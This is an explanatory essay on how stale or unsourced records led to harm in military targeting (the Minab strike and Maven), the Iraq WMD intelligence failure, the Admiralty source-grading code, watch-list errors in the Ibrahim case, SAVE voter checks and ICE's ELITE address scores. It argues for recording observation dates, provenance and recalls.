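Critics blamed AI in the days after the strike, but officials told the *Times* in March that the mistake was probably human error and unlikely to have been caused by new technology. Albergotti's sources also blamed human error. They said the people who build target lists had missed changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database.

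Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in more information than human analysts. An internet search or a closer look at the images could have prevented the strike. But the military already had software that could compare satellite pictures for changes. Reviewers normally asked for that comparison only when they had noticed something odd, so it was little help with records that looked normal. It is unclear whether anyone asked for it here.

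Some targeting experts want software to compare target entries with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review. This would be an independent check, unlike a second review of the same entry. An enemy could add false schools to a public map, but an analyst reviewing the anomaly might notice.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) also blames people, but mainly those who designed the decision process rather than individual analysts. Crootof notes that the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and then cut their positions. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents had found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Crootof suggests that poor information fed into a target-selection system probably led to the strike, but still sees a risk in AI because it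 produces bad results from bad data at unprecedented speed.

Woodcock and Dorsey's explanation centres on speed. They accept that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argue that systems such as Maven turned old data into action quickly and left officers less opportunity to verify it. When software produces thousands of suggestions, people start approving its output instead of investigating each target. A smooth interface also makes it hard for them to see where the data came from. When designers remove delays as inefficient, they may also remove the time in which someone would have had doubts.

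Five thousand targets in 96 hours is a high pace, about one every 70 seconds, but this is an average over four days early in the war and does not show how long anyone spent on the school. Reviewers had also missed the change in earlier years, when they were not working at wartime speed. More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look at the building rather than its entry.

Maven could have contributed less directly. If CSIS is right about the tenfold increase, the United States could previously have struck only about 100 targets on the first day. Many sites would have had to wait, perhaps long enough for somebody to check them. But the naval base might still have been among the 100, since Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority.

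The case for command failure is based on the bypassed warnings. Unlike the other accounts, it explains why officers who knew the data was old did not recheck it. In September, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, Crust News reported. The mission concluded that the school was clearly identifiable and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The US State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

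These explanations are compatible. Analysts left a false description uncorrected for years, and Maven probably helped the military use its records faster than it could check them. Commanders had the last good opportunity to prevent the strike and, if CNN's sources are right, knew enough to do so. Their failure therefore seems the most serious of the three. Bloomberg's account makes it hard to keep calling AI's role incidental, but it does not support blaming the software for the original mistake.

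### Who answers for the data

Palantir built the platform, but the DIA maintained the records and Central Command selected the targets. A vendor in this position can reasonably argue that it did not produce the bad data and could not visit Minab to correct it. Its customer can reply that the vendor decided how the data was displayed, and that presenting a target without showing how old the data is encourages users to trust it more than they should.

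International humanitarian law requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible" to confirm that the target is not civilian, as quoted by Woodcock and Dorsey. Buying a system from a company does not transfer that duty to the company. The age of the database does not excuse a commander either, because knowing that the information is old is a reason to check it.

Crootof doubts that companies can be an effective check in any case. Military contractors generally have an incentive to talk up their products and are protected from product liability, so others bear the consequences of defects. Crootof describes Anthropic as an exception. The company told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for use with autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling Claude Gov, the version of Claude for defence work, a supply chain risk. Other vendors could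 conclude that it is safer to keep quiet about their products' limitations.

A vendor can still make its customer's duty easier or harder to carry out. Its software can show the observation date next to each target, keep warnings from the source database, and require an officer to record a reason before overriding one. If the DIA had supplied the date for the Minab building, these features might have forced somebody to write down why a building last confirmed as military in 2016 or earlier did not need another look.

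## Iraq's weapons reports and the grading of intelligence sources

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons and said it could make more in mobile factories. They set out these claims in a National Intelligence Estimate, a paper that gives policymakers the agencies' joint view. After the US-led invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no evidence of mobile factories. It concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed the last of its biological agents by 1992.

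Unlike the faulty building records behind the Belgrade and Minab strikes, the claims about Iraq's mobile factories came mainly from people. Some of them had lied, so their reports were wrong from the start and an age limit could not have caught them. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to explain the failure. Its 2005 report examined two informants in detail. One was an Iraqi code-named Curveball, and the other was a defector associated with an exile group, the Iraqi National Congress (INC).

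| Date | Curveball | INC defector |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 to September 2001 | Almost 100 reports go out to US agencies | |
| February 2002 | | US officers question him |
| May 2002 | | A notice warns that he is a fabricator |
| July 2002 | | Analysts begin to use his report again |
| October 2002 | The estimate relies on him | The estimate uses his report |
| 5 February 2003 | The US speech to the United Nations relies on him | The speech uses his report |
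| May 2004 | The CIA recalls his reports | |

### Curveball's hundred reports

The National Security Archive (2007) names Curveball, a chemical engineer, as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. Germany's foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the human intelligence branch of the DIA, the agency whose database later listed the Minab school as a naval building. The Germans would not let US officers interview him, saying he refused to speak to Americans.

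The DIA branch sent out his reports without checking him. One of its officials told the commission that the branch was only a "conduit", and that if analysts believed the information, the source was validated. The commission called this a major failure. Analysts can judge whether a story is consistent and technically plausible, but someone who works with informants has to find out whether the man had the access he claimed.

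CIA analysts examined his story in 2000 and found it detailed, technically sound and consistent with earlier intelligence. In 2001, two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the path his mobile factories supposedly used. The analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites, an explanation they could have used to dismiss almost any picture that contradicted him.

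There were also warnings about the man himself. A US official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002, another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

German officials later said that they had warned the Americans. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, Curveball's handlers described his information as vague, mostly secondhand and impossible to confirm. US officials told the commission that the German service had officially backed him, but that over lunch in autumn 2002 one of its representatives had privately called him crazy and possibly a fabricator. The commission interviewed neither Curveball nor his German handlers, so its account of what the Germans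 told the CIA comes from the American side.

### How one source became several

In December 2000, an intelligence report attributed the claims to "a single source" and said the agencies could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001, the CIA's weapons analysts were writing that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three such agents. In September 2002, CIA director George Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq could make them in mobile units. The words "single source" had disappeared by then, although nearly all the evidence still came from Curveball.

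The October 2002 estimate attributed its claims about the mobile factories to multiple sources. This was literally true, since it had one report from each of three other people in addition to Curveball's hundred or so. One of the three was the INC defector. Another took back his claims in October 2003, but nobody recalled or corrected his report.

Repetition had the same effect in the short articles the president read each morning. The WMD Commission warns at the start of its *Case Study* chapter on Iraq that daily reports on one topic look like growing evidence, even when they all come from a single source.

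Curveball's claims about biological weapons also influenced the assessment of chemical weapons. The estimate said Iraq had restarted chemical weapons production, mainly because satellite pictures showed suspicious trucks at ammunition depots. Some analysts had doubts, but they came to think Iraq was hiding a chemical programme too, partly because they believed it had mobile biological factories. One CIA analyst said that "much of the CW confidence" came from confidence about biological weapons. Tracing citations would probably miss this link, because it ran through what the analysts already believed.

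After the invasion, troops found two trailers, and a CIA assessment in May 2003 described them as probable mobile biological weapons plants. When Curveball saw photographs of the trailers, he picked out components similar to those he had described. This check was circular because it used Curveball to confirm his own story. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

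### The people with doubts and the people who relied on him

The CIA officers who dealt with the German service distrusted Curveball but did not know how much depended on him. Their division chief thought the lunchtime warning was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other evidence. He said he could not imagine that Curveball was "it". James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, did not recall knowing in December 2002 that Curveball was so central. Pavitt's deputy said he learned only after the war how much had depended on Curveball.

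Readers of the estimate had the opposite problem, because they could see the conclusion but not the doubts. A count of reports by source, printed beside the judgment about mobile factories, would have helped both groups.

At a meeting on 19 December 2002, a senior officer from the doubting division argued that nobody had vetted Curveball. The officer said the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to one of the sites, and that he could have learned some of what he knew from public sources. A CIA weapons analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, accurate and confirmed by another source. The executive assistant who had called the meeting relied on the analyst and played down the division's doubts in his draft summary. The commission found that criticism of Curveball generally became milder when officials wrote it down or passed it upward.

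Accounts differ on how far up the CIA the doubts about Curveball went. The division chief said that he told the deputy director, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that he mentioned problems with the source to Tenet the night before secretary of state Colin Powell spoke at the United Nations. McLaughlin did not remember such a meeting, and Tenet said that Curveball had not come up. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but found no evidence that CIA leaders passed them to Powell.

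### The fabrication notice of 2002

In his only report, the INC defector claimed that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. A foreign intelligence service and the CIA soon judged him a fabricator. The DIA issued a notice to that effect in May 2002, but analysts began using his report again two months later.

The DIA had sent the notice as a separate message, without recalling the report or attaching the notice to it electronically. To avoid the mistake, an analyst who opened the report had to work out which source it came from, which was not always obvious from the text, and remember the notice about that source.

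A DIA division chief who remembered the notice, and knew that the defector was a bad source, attended both meetings at which officials reviewed Powell's speech, on 2 and 3 February 2003. He said nothing because he did not realise that the passage about mobile laboratories drew on that defector, and nothing in front of him showed the connection. In Minab, an analyst's 2019 note about changes at the site was similarly disconnected from the target database.

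The commission called this failure even more indefensible than the reliance on Curveball, but its effect was much smaller. The CIA concluded after the war that reporting from INC sources had a negligible effect on the agencies' overall judgments. If the DIA had attached its notice, the estimate would have lost one weak piece of evidence but would still have relied on Curveball.

### Why recalls came late

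A recall notice tells users that an earlier report is withdrawn or wrong. Curveball's case shows how long an agency can take to send one. By the end of October 2003, analysts investigating in Iraq had reported that his story was "all false". He had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed his office had started the secret programme. He also claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records that the CIA had obtained by January 2004 confirmed he was abroad at the time. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and the recall followed in May.

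Managers had reasons to wait. They wanted the Iraq Survey Group to finish its work, they were still trying to get access to Curveball, and their own analysts disagreed. Some of those analysts also said that managers worried about how a retreat would look to the CIA's leaders and to "downtown," meaning the White House. The CIA could have avoided most of this difficulty by temporarily marking the reports as under review in October 2003, without deciding whether Curveball had lied.

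In April 2003, the CIA also recalled reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The reports relied on forged documents, which US agencies had received in early October 2002 but did not examine properly for months. In June, the CIA told its director that the remaining reports were not enough to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. This reassessment mattered as much as the recall, because conclusions drawn from a withdrawn report stay in place until someone reconsiders them.

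By 2005, the DIA had begun reissuing a fabricator's reports with the warning attached, and the CIA director was working on similar rules for all the agencies. But the commission found that the agencies still had no electronic way to track which sources had gone into a finished paper or briefing. They could attach a warning to the original report, but could not trace everyone who had already relied on it.

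### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services have a standard way to warn readers that a source may be unreliable before anyone proves its claims false. The Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses, gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. The table below gives a shortened version of the US Army's criteria for the letters, which Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces.

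| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts, always reliable in the past | 1 | Confirmed by other, independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, mostly valid information in the past | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable: doubts, some valid information in the past | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts, some valid information in the past | 4 | Doubtfully true |
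| E | Unreliable: invalid information in the past | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that the grader has too little information to judge the source or the claim, as with a new informant or a claim that nobody can check against other information, so they do not rank below the other grades.

The invented city from the flood example could use the code. Suppose a caretaker has told the city about ten buildings, and inspectors later found him right about nine. The city has minor doubts about him, so it grades him B. He now says that building B contains flats. Several people have registered that address with the post office, which fits his claim, but nobody has confirmed it, so the city grades the information 2, making the full grade B2. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, by pangearesearch, explains that a B2 means the source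 has a strong record and the claim fits other reporting but lacks independent confirmation. If an inspector then visited and saw the flats, the information's grade would change to 1, while the caretaker's would stay at B.

Grading the source and the information separately would have made Curveball's status clearer. The 2002 estimate described him as a defector "deemed credible". Analysts apparently meant that his claims were technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought they were vouching for the man. A fair reliability grade for him would have been F, since no US officer had been able to question him properly and nobody had established his record.

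A liar can earn a good rating for credibility more easily than one for reliability. Curveball's story matched what analysts already believed, and a fabricator who reads the news can usually manage that. Grading reports carefully also doesn't guarantee sensible conclusions. The agencies rated none of the human-source reports that Iraq was making chemical weapons as highly reliable and only six as moderately reliable, yet they judged with high confidence in the estimate that Iraq possessed such weapons.

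### What the grade leaves out

An Admiralty grade does not expire. If the caretaker sent his message in 2019 and nobody regraded it, it would still be a B2 in 2026, even if the owner had since turned the flats into offices. The letter can also become outdated, because an informant may lose the job that gave him access. A reader therefore needs to see the observation date next to the grade.

The grade also doesn't identify the source. Agencies conceal informants' identities to protect them, so two reports from one person can reach an analyst through different services and look independent. An analyst who treats one report as confirmation of the other will wrongly grade the claim a 1.

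Suppose an analyst thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report from that source raises the probability to 80%. A second report from an independent source of the same quality raises it to about 94% (odds of 16 to 1), and four such sources would raise it above 99%. But if the second report is the first source repeating himself, the probability should stay at 80%. If he would have told the story whether or not it was true, his reports should leave the probability at 50%.

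A grade under the code therefore depends heavily on whether the sources are independent, which the grader often cannot check. An agency could give each informant a permanent number that reveals nothing else about him, so that an analyst could see when two reports shared a source. The numbers would not show when two informants had heard the same rumour, so someone would still have to ask how each of them knew.

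### How officers use the grades

The US Army studied the code in the 1960s and 1970s, when it was developing computer systems to process battlefield reports. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, summarises Baker, McKendry and Mace's 1968 study of reports from a field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had a grade. Of those that did, 87% had one of the six grades in which the letter and number match, from A1 and B2 down to F6, and 74% were graded B2.

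A grade that most reports share does little to help a reader choose between them. In 2019, Daniel Irwin and David Mandel suggested that B2 is popular because it makes a report look valuable without sounding overconfident. Even careful graders can be expected to produce some correlation between source and information grades, because reliable sources tend to supply true information.

In a follow-up, Baker and Mace asked officers on an intelligence course to grade reports. The officers' grades differed from the school's about 15% of the time for the reliability of the source and 49% for the information itself. A flow chart that led them to a grade step by step did not improve their answers.

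Samet then tested how officers read the grades. About 60 people attended each of two sessions, held two weeks apart. The analysis covered 37 Army captains who were close to finishing an intelligence course. It excluded 12 people who attended both sessions but gave incoherent answers. In one task, the captains learned that an enemy would attack one of two camps, and they had one report pointing to each camp. One report in each pair had the better letter, and the other had the better number. Across 100 pairs, the captains sided with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

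They also estimated the probability that a report with a given grade was true. Their estimates averaged 81% for B2, 75% for a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1), and 38% for an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5). Lowering the source's reliability by two letters reduced the estimate about as much as lowering the report's credibility by one number.

The captains' individual estimates varied widely around these averages. When they saw only the letter C, "fairly reliable", their estimates ranged from 40% to 80%, and the range was the same for the number 3, "possibly true". They largely agreed on the order of the grades, but a reader could easily take a grade to mean 75% when the grader meant 45%.

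The official instructions said to judge the source and the information separately. Only ten captains treated the two as independent when they guessed a missing letter or number, and 24 of the 37 said they could not judge them independently. Samet suggested replacing both ratings with a single probability that the report is true. This would remove the vague words, but it would also hide why a report is doubtful. Someone deciding whether to question an informant again needs to know whether the problem is the informant or the claim.

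Newer studies have tested how consistently one person reads the same grade. In 2023, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues asked intelligence analysts to judge the same items twice. The analysts' answers were more stable when the letter and number matched, as in A1 and E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 and E1. Unlike Samet's captains, the analysts did not clearly give the number more weight than the letter.

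That work used small samples, and its way of scoring consistency may have favoured extreme grades. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated the test with a different scoring method on 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 people without intelligence experience. Participants answered questions about each item's accuracy, informativeness and likely use, and their answers were again more consistent when the letter and number agreed. Only 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales.

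This result is awkward because two separate ratings should be most useful when they conflict. It also matters for anyone who wants software, including a language model, to read graded reports. The 81% that a developer could substitute for B2 is the average of what 37 captains thought in the 1970s, not a measure of how often B2 reports turn out to be true. To measure that, an agency would have to keep old grades and compare them with what it later learned.

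### What US directives now require

After the Iraq failure, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set common rules for written analysis. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, replaced a version from 2007. The first of its nine standards for good analysis is to describe the quality and credibility of the sources. Analysts can mention factors such as a source's access, motives and possible bias, how old the information is, and whether it is still current. They must also explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. Later amendments require annual training in these standards.

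The companion directive, ODNI's ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote each time an analyst directly cites a source. It also provides for source descriptors, which explain what affects the quality of a single source, and source summary statements, which assess the evidence as a whole. An accurate summary statement in the 2002 estimate would have shown that almost everything about the mobile factories came from one defector whom US officers had not been able to question.

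Both directives mainly help a reader trace backward from a paper to its sources. An endnote identifies a report, but two cited reports can still come from the same informant without the reader knowing. A recall requires tracing forward from the withdrawn report to every paper that cited it. ODNI has published a technical specification for machine-readable source citations, partly so that collectors can see how often, and how, analysts use their information. An agency with complete machine-readable citations could also use them to find the papers affected by a recall. It would still miss cases like the chemical weapons judgment, where analysts relied on a source's claims without citing them.

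### Citing AI-generated content

On 2 December 2024, ODNI signed another standard, ICS 206-01, on citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that it also covers AI-powered services. According to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, the standard contains the first citation rules for machine learning, computer vision and generative AI.

Every source now needs a descriptor. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, a guide from the software vendor Babel Street, quotes a definition of this as a short narrative of the factors that affect "the quality or credibility of a single source". The guide's sample citation for AI-generated text identifies the platform and the prompt.

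This is useful because a reader learns that a machine wrote the text and what someone asked it to do. It is less useful for tracing, because the same prompt can produce different answers, and neither the prompt nor the platform's name shows which documents the system read. An analyst who cites a news article and an AI summary of it might also appear to have two sources instead of one. The descriptor could prevent this by listing the documents behind the summary, if the AI service records them.

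ODNI's *ICD 505*, the agencies' directive on AI, adds little here because it refers bias in analysis back to ICD 203. ICS 206-01 was written for public and commercial information, not for secret reports like the INC defector's. If a language model had summarised his report in July 2002, citing the model and the prompt would not have revealed that the summary depended on him. The May notice could have reached the summary's readers only if the system had kept a list of the reports it used and somebody had checked that list for warnings.

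## Government records about people: the no-fly list, citizenship files and address scores

In November 2004, an FBI agent in San Jose, California, filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. He meant to put her on several watch lists, but not on the no-fly list. He ticked the wrong boxes, and on 2 January 2005 police at San Francisco airport handcuffed her and held her for about two hours.

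Ibrahim sued, and the government conceded at trial that she was no threat to national security. In *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), Judge William Alsup ordered the government to trace the mistake through all its watch lists and correct it. His order required much more than the DIA had done in 2002, when it warned that an informant was a fabricator but did not attach the warning to his report.

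### A form filled in backwards

The form had a box beside each watch list, and agents had to tick the lists where a person should not appear, according to an account in Just Security by one of Ibrahim's expert witnesses. The agent instead ticked the four lists he wanted her on, which were the State Department's visa lookout list (CLASS), the "selectee" list of passengers for extra screening, and two lists that the United States shares with Canada and Australia. The form therefore kept Ibrahim off those four and put her on the two he had left blank, the no-fly list and a border inspection system.

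He learned of his mistake in September 2013, when lawyers questioned him under oath. An automatic message naming the lists she had been placed on would probably have alerted him within days.

The FBI runs the Terrorist Screening Center, which keeps a central database of known and suspected terrorists. Each entry specifies which other lists should include the person, and the database exports their details to those lists. The evidence goes into a separate, classified database, so an airline receives a name without the reason it was listed.

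Ibrahim came off the no-fly list around the day of her arrest, but she kept moving on and off other lists for years.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2004 | Ibrahim goes onto the central database, the no-fly list and the border system |
| January 2005 | She comes off the no-fly list but stays on the central database, the selectee list and CLASS |
| 31 January 2005 | The State Department revokes her student visa |
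| December 2005 | She comes off the selectee list and goes onto the lists for Canada and Australia |
| September 2006 | She comes off the central database |
| March 2007 | She goes back on |
| May 2007 | She comes off again |
| October 2009 | She goes back on under a secret exception to the usual standard |
| December 2009 | The State Department refuses her a new visa |

Nobody at the trial showed why her name went to Canada and Australia in December 2005, why it returned to the central database in 2007, or how it came to be on the selectee list and CLASS in January 2005, even though the form had excluded her from both. A log of who made each change, when and why would have contained the answers.

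### Revoking a visa without knowing the reason

The day after Ibrahim's arrest, a State Department official wrote an email about a stack of visas awaiting revocation, including hers. The visas were in the stack because of entries from the FBI's office for gangs and terrorism, and the files contained "virtually no derogatory information". To find out why the FBI was interested in each person, someone would have had to call the agent on each case. The official wrote that the State Department office did not have time for this, so it would treat the opening of an investigation as a sign that the person might be ineligible for a visa.

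In the Belgrade case, reviewers trusted a location without knowing how an officer had estimated it, whereas the visa officials knew that the basis for the entries was missing and acted anyway. In February, one of them guessed that Ibrahim could probably have a visa, but explained that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later".

The wrongly ticked boxes may not have caused the revocation. The agent had wanted Ibrahim on the visa lookout list, so a correct form could have led to the same result. Alsup found it reasonable for her to suspect that her later troubles came from the original mistake, but he did not find that the mistake had caused them.

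### What the order requires

Alsup's order names ten databases and lists, including the central database, the classified one and the lists for Canada and Australia. For each of them, officials had to do four things in practice by noon on 15 April 2014:

1. Search for every entry that identified Ibrahim.
2. Establish which entries came from the 2004 form.
3. Delete those designations, or add a correction in the same paragraph.
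4. Describe the steps they had taken in a declaration signed under oath.

Correcting the central database was not enough, because the correction would not automatically reach data already exported from it. An error could survive in CLASS, for example, which the State Department maintains separately. The invented city had the same problem when a clerk corrected its old register but not the copy.

Tracing each entry to its source is probably the hardest part. The order left the 2009 entry in place, so officials couldn't delete everything under Ibrahim's name. They had to know which nomination had produced each entry, and a copy containing only a name and a code would not show that. Software can identify the copies an error has reached only if someone logged each export.

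Deleting a false accusation removes it from view, but if somebody later reloads an old copy, nothing warns the next reader that it is wrong. A correction in the same paragraph stays with the accusation when someone copies the whole paragraph, so correcting is safer where old copies may survive, although it leaves the accusation visible.

The order covered only databases that the defendants maintained, so it probably did not apply to any copies that Canada or Australia had made. Ibrahim could not inspect the secret lists, so she had to take the sworn declarations largely on trust.

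### After the ruling

Alsup ordered the government to tell Ibrahim that she had been off the no-fly list since 2005, which legal ground it had used to refuse her visas, and that she could apply for a waiver. He did not overturn the refusals. He had read the classified information behind them, which was unrelated to the agent's form, and concluded that, if accurate, it justified the refusals.

The dispute then turned to her lawyers' fees. An appendix to the Department of Justice's later petition to the Supreme Court lists two fee orders from 2014 and an appeal. Those orders did not test how thoroughly officials had searched the databases.

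Errors in watch lists were common at the time. Alsup cites a 2007 Justice Department audit that examined 105 records and found that 38% had errors or inconsistencies that the screening center's own quality checks had missed. When the center reviewed the whole no-fly list in 2006 and early 2007, it concluded that the list should shrink from 71,872 records to 34,230. Some of that reduction may reflect a stricter standard rather than mistakes.

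The center also found that 45% of the records behind travellers' complaints were inaccurate, incomplete, out of date or wrongly included. People with wrong records have more reason to complain, so the share among all records was probably lower.

Ibrahim's daughter, a US citizen born in Seattle, had an entry in the same central database. She was due to testify at the trial but could not board her flight from Kuala Lumpur. Her entry belonged to a category meant for deciding whether foreigners could enter the US. Border officials worked out within six minutes that she appeared to be a citizen, but they still requested extra screening, and the airline received an email with the subject "possible no board request". Officials added her citizenship to the database the next day.

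### Citizenship in Social Security files

The Social Security Administration records people's citizenship when they apply for a Social Security number. When someone later becomes a citizen through the immigration authorities, their Social Security file often stays unchanged.

Suppose a woman gets her Social Security number in 2012 as a permanent resident, becomes a citizen in 2019 and registers to vote in 2020. In 2026, her file at the Social Security Administration still lists her as a non-citizen. The entry was correct on its observation date in 2012, but it is not evidence that she registered unlawfully in 2020.

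Many immigrants naturalise, but few citizens lose their citizenship, so a 20-year-old record that lists someone as a citizen is usually still right, while one that lists them as a non-citizen may well be wrong. A sensible system would flag only old non-citizen entries as possibly outdated.

In 2006, the inspector general, SSA OIG, checked a sample of the agency's records against information from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which handles naturalisation. Of 810 records that listed foreign-born people as citizens, 62 (7.7%) were wrong. The auditors estimated that about 616,420 people in the whole file had the same error. Given the sample size, the true number could plausibly have been between about 470,000 and 760,000.

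These people were non-citizens whose files listed them as citizens, the reverse of the naturalisation problem. A voter check that relied on the files would miss them but would flag the woman in the example as a suspect.

The auditors also estimated that 17.8 million of the 435 million records, or 4.1%, had discrepancies that could produce a wrong answer in an employment check. They still called the file's accuracy noteworthy. Their figures are now 20 years old, so judging today's file would require a new audit.

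### SAVE and the voter rolls

Agencies have long used SAVE, a DHS system, to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. The Trump administration overhauled it, connected it to Social Security data and urged states to use it to look for non-citizens on their voter rolls.

In July 2026, ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026) reported that some state officials had found faulty data in the system, known as SAVE. A month earlier, Singh's *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program* (2026) had warned that misuse of SAVE could deprive Americans of their vote.

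A report published on 7 December found that 22% of the people SAVE had flagged were US citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026) gives a similar figure but relies on the same report, so it is not independent confirmation.

At that rate, a state that used SAVE to flag 1,000 voters would have flagged 220 citizens. An official deciding whether to cancel a flagged person's registration needs to know how often flags are wrong, which is more than one time in five. The error rate looks tiny only when the 220 mistakes are divided by all of the state's several million registered voters. The true share of citizens among flagged voters could be higher if nobody had established the status of some of the others.

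Citizenship records with few errors can still produce many false flags when checked against a voter roll, because the check picks out the people whose records are most likely to be outdated. Suppose 10,000 people are recorded as non-citizens, and 500 of them have since naturalised. Of those 500, 300 have registered to vote, as have 20 of the 9,500 who are still non-citizens. The check flags 320 people, and 300 of them (94%) are citizens, even though only 5% of the records are wrong.

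These numbers are invented. The reported share of false flags is much lower, perhaps because SAVE also uses immigration records that show naturalisations. The share will also vary between counties, depending on how many naturalised citizens live there.

The government has continued to promote the system. In September, the Supreme Court allowed it back into use, as NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reported. The decision did not update anyone's Social Security file.

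The best argument for SAVE is that a flag marks only a possible non-citizen and should start an inquiry. This is reasonable if officials look for a naturalisation record before they contact the voter. If they instead send a letter and cancel the registration when the voter doesn't reply, a citizen who misses the letter can lose their vote.

### ELITE's address score

ELITE is a tool from Palantir, the company behind the Maven platform, that helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers find people to deport. The news site 404 Media obtained the tool's user guide and described it in January 2026. According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, the tool fills a map with potential targets and brings up a dossier on each one. The site later published a version of the guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

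Each dossier contains the person's address, its source and a confidence score out of 100. The score depends on the source of the address and how recent the data is, according to Cox (2026) in *USA*, a republished extract of the January report. Two example scores in the guide are 98.95 and 77.25. Sources can include the health department, the immigration service and CLEAR, which may be a commercial data product sold by Thomson Reuters.

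Showing the source improves on the Minab target list, if the reports about that list are right. Merging the source and age of an address into one number is less helpful, because an officer can't tell whether a score of 77 means a recent address from a weak source or an old address from a good one. An old address needs a new visit, while one from a weak source needs confirmation from another source. Samet's proposal to replace the Admiralty code's two grades with one probability had the same drawback.

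The score also depends on which date it uses. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in its 2025 inventory of AI uses, describes how language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants for ELITE. If a model extracts an address in 2026 from a 2017 warrant, the entry date is 2026, but the observation date is 2017 or earlier. A score that counts from the entry date will make the address look nine years more recent than it is.

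### Does the score predict where people live?

If the scores were accurate percentages, about one in 95 addresses scored 98.95 would be wrong, as would nearly one in four scored 77.25. To test whether they are, ICE would have to record what officers found at each address and compare the results with the scores. Cox reports that ICE pays private investigators and bounty hunters to help verify addresses, so it should have some of the necessary data. Neither ICE nor Palantir appears to have published such a comparison, and neither Palantir nor DHS responded to Cox's requests for comment.

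The main public evidence on the app's accuracy is testimony from a court case in Oregon. The Daily Beast's *ICE Agents Admit Using Creepy Spy Tech in Deportation Frenzy* quotes an ICE officer, J.B., who said, "The app could say 100 percent, and it's wrong." He added that officers still did their own checks. According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, the judge highlighted testimony that the tool's leads were generally "not accurate".

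J.B. used the tool in his work and had no obvious reason to disparage it. But his testimony doesn't show how often the tool is wrong, and officers may remember wasted trips better than successful ones.

### What an officer needs to know

Even a perfect address score would not indicate whether the person at the address is in the country unlawfully. Officers testified that the map showed people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities. It could include people who had since become citizens, so an officer could see a score of 99 for the home of someone whom ICE has no power to deport.

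The score is even less useful when officers target an area. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* describes how officers can draw a boundary on a map and get a list of everyone recorded inside it. Suppose 300 adults live in an apartment complex and the tool lists 20 people there, each with an accurate score of 90. About 18 of them will live there, so an adult resident seen leaving the complex has only a 6% chance of being on the list.

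On 30 October 2025, ICE officers detained at least 31 people in Woodburn, Oregon. J.B.'s team had a verbal goal of eight arrests a day. Officers watched a man get into a van, looked up the number plate and found that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving.

During the operation, officers also arrested a woman identified in court as M-J-M-A-. A face-matching app gave two possible identities for her, and the officer using it was unsure whether either was right. The team then wrote in its arrest records that she had entered the country unlawfully, although she had come on a valid visa. Other officials might later rely on this false record.

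DHS does not class ELITE as "high-impact" AI. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) quotes the federal definition, which covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. DHS initially presumed that ELITE met this definition, but decided otherwise because the AI only extracts and standardises addresses, and because officers validate the results before acting.

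That reasoning depends on officers doing the checks. J.B. said they did, but in the case of the Woodburn van, officers acted before they had confirmed whom they were following. One operation cannot show how common this is. Still, DHS should have evidence about how officers use the tool in the field before it exempts the tool because of their checks.

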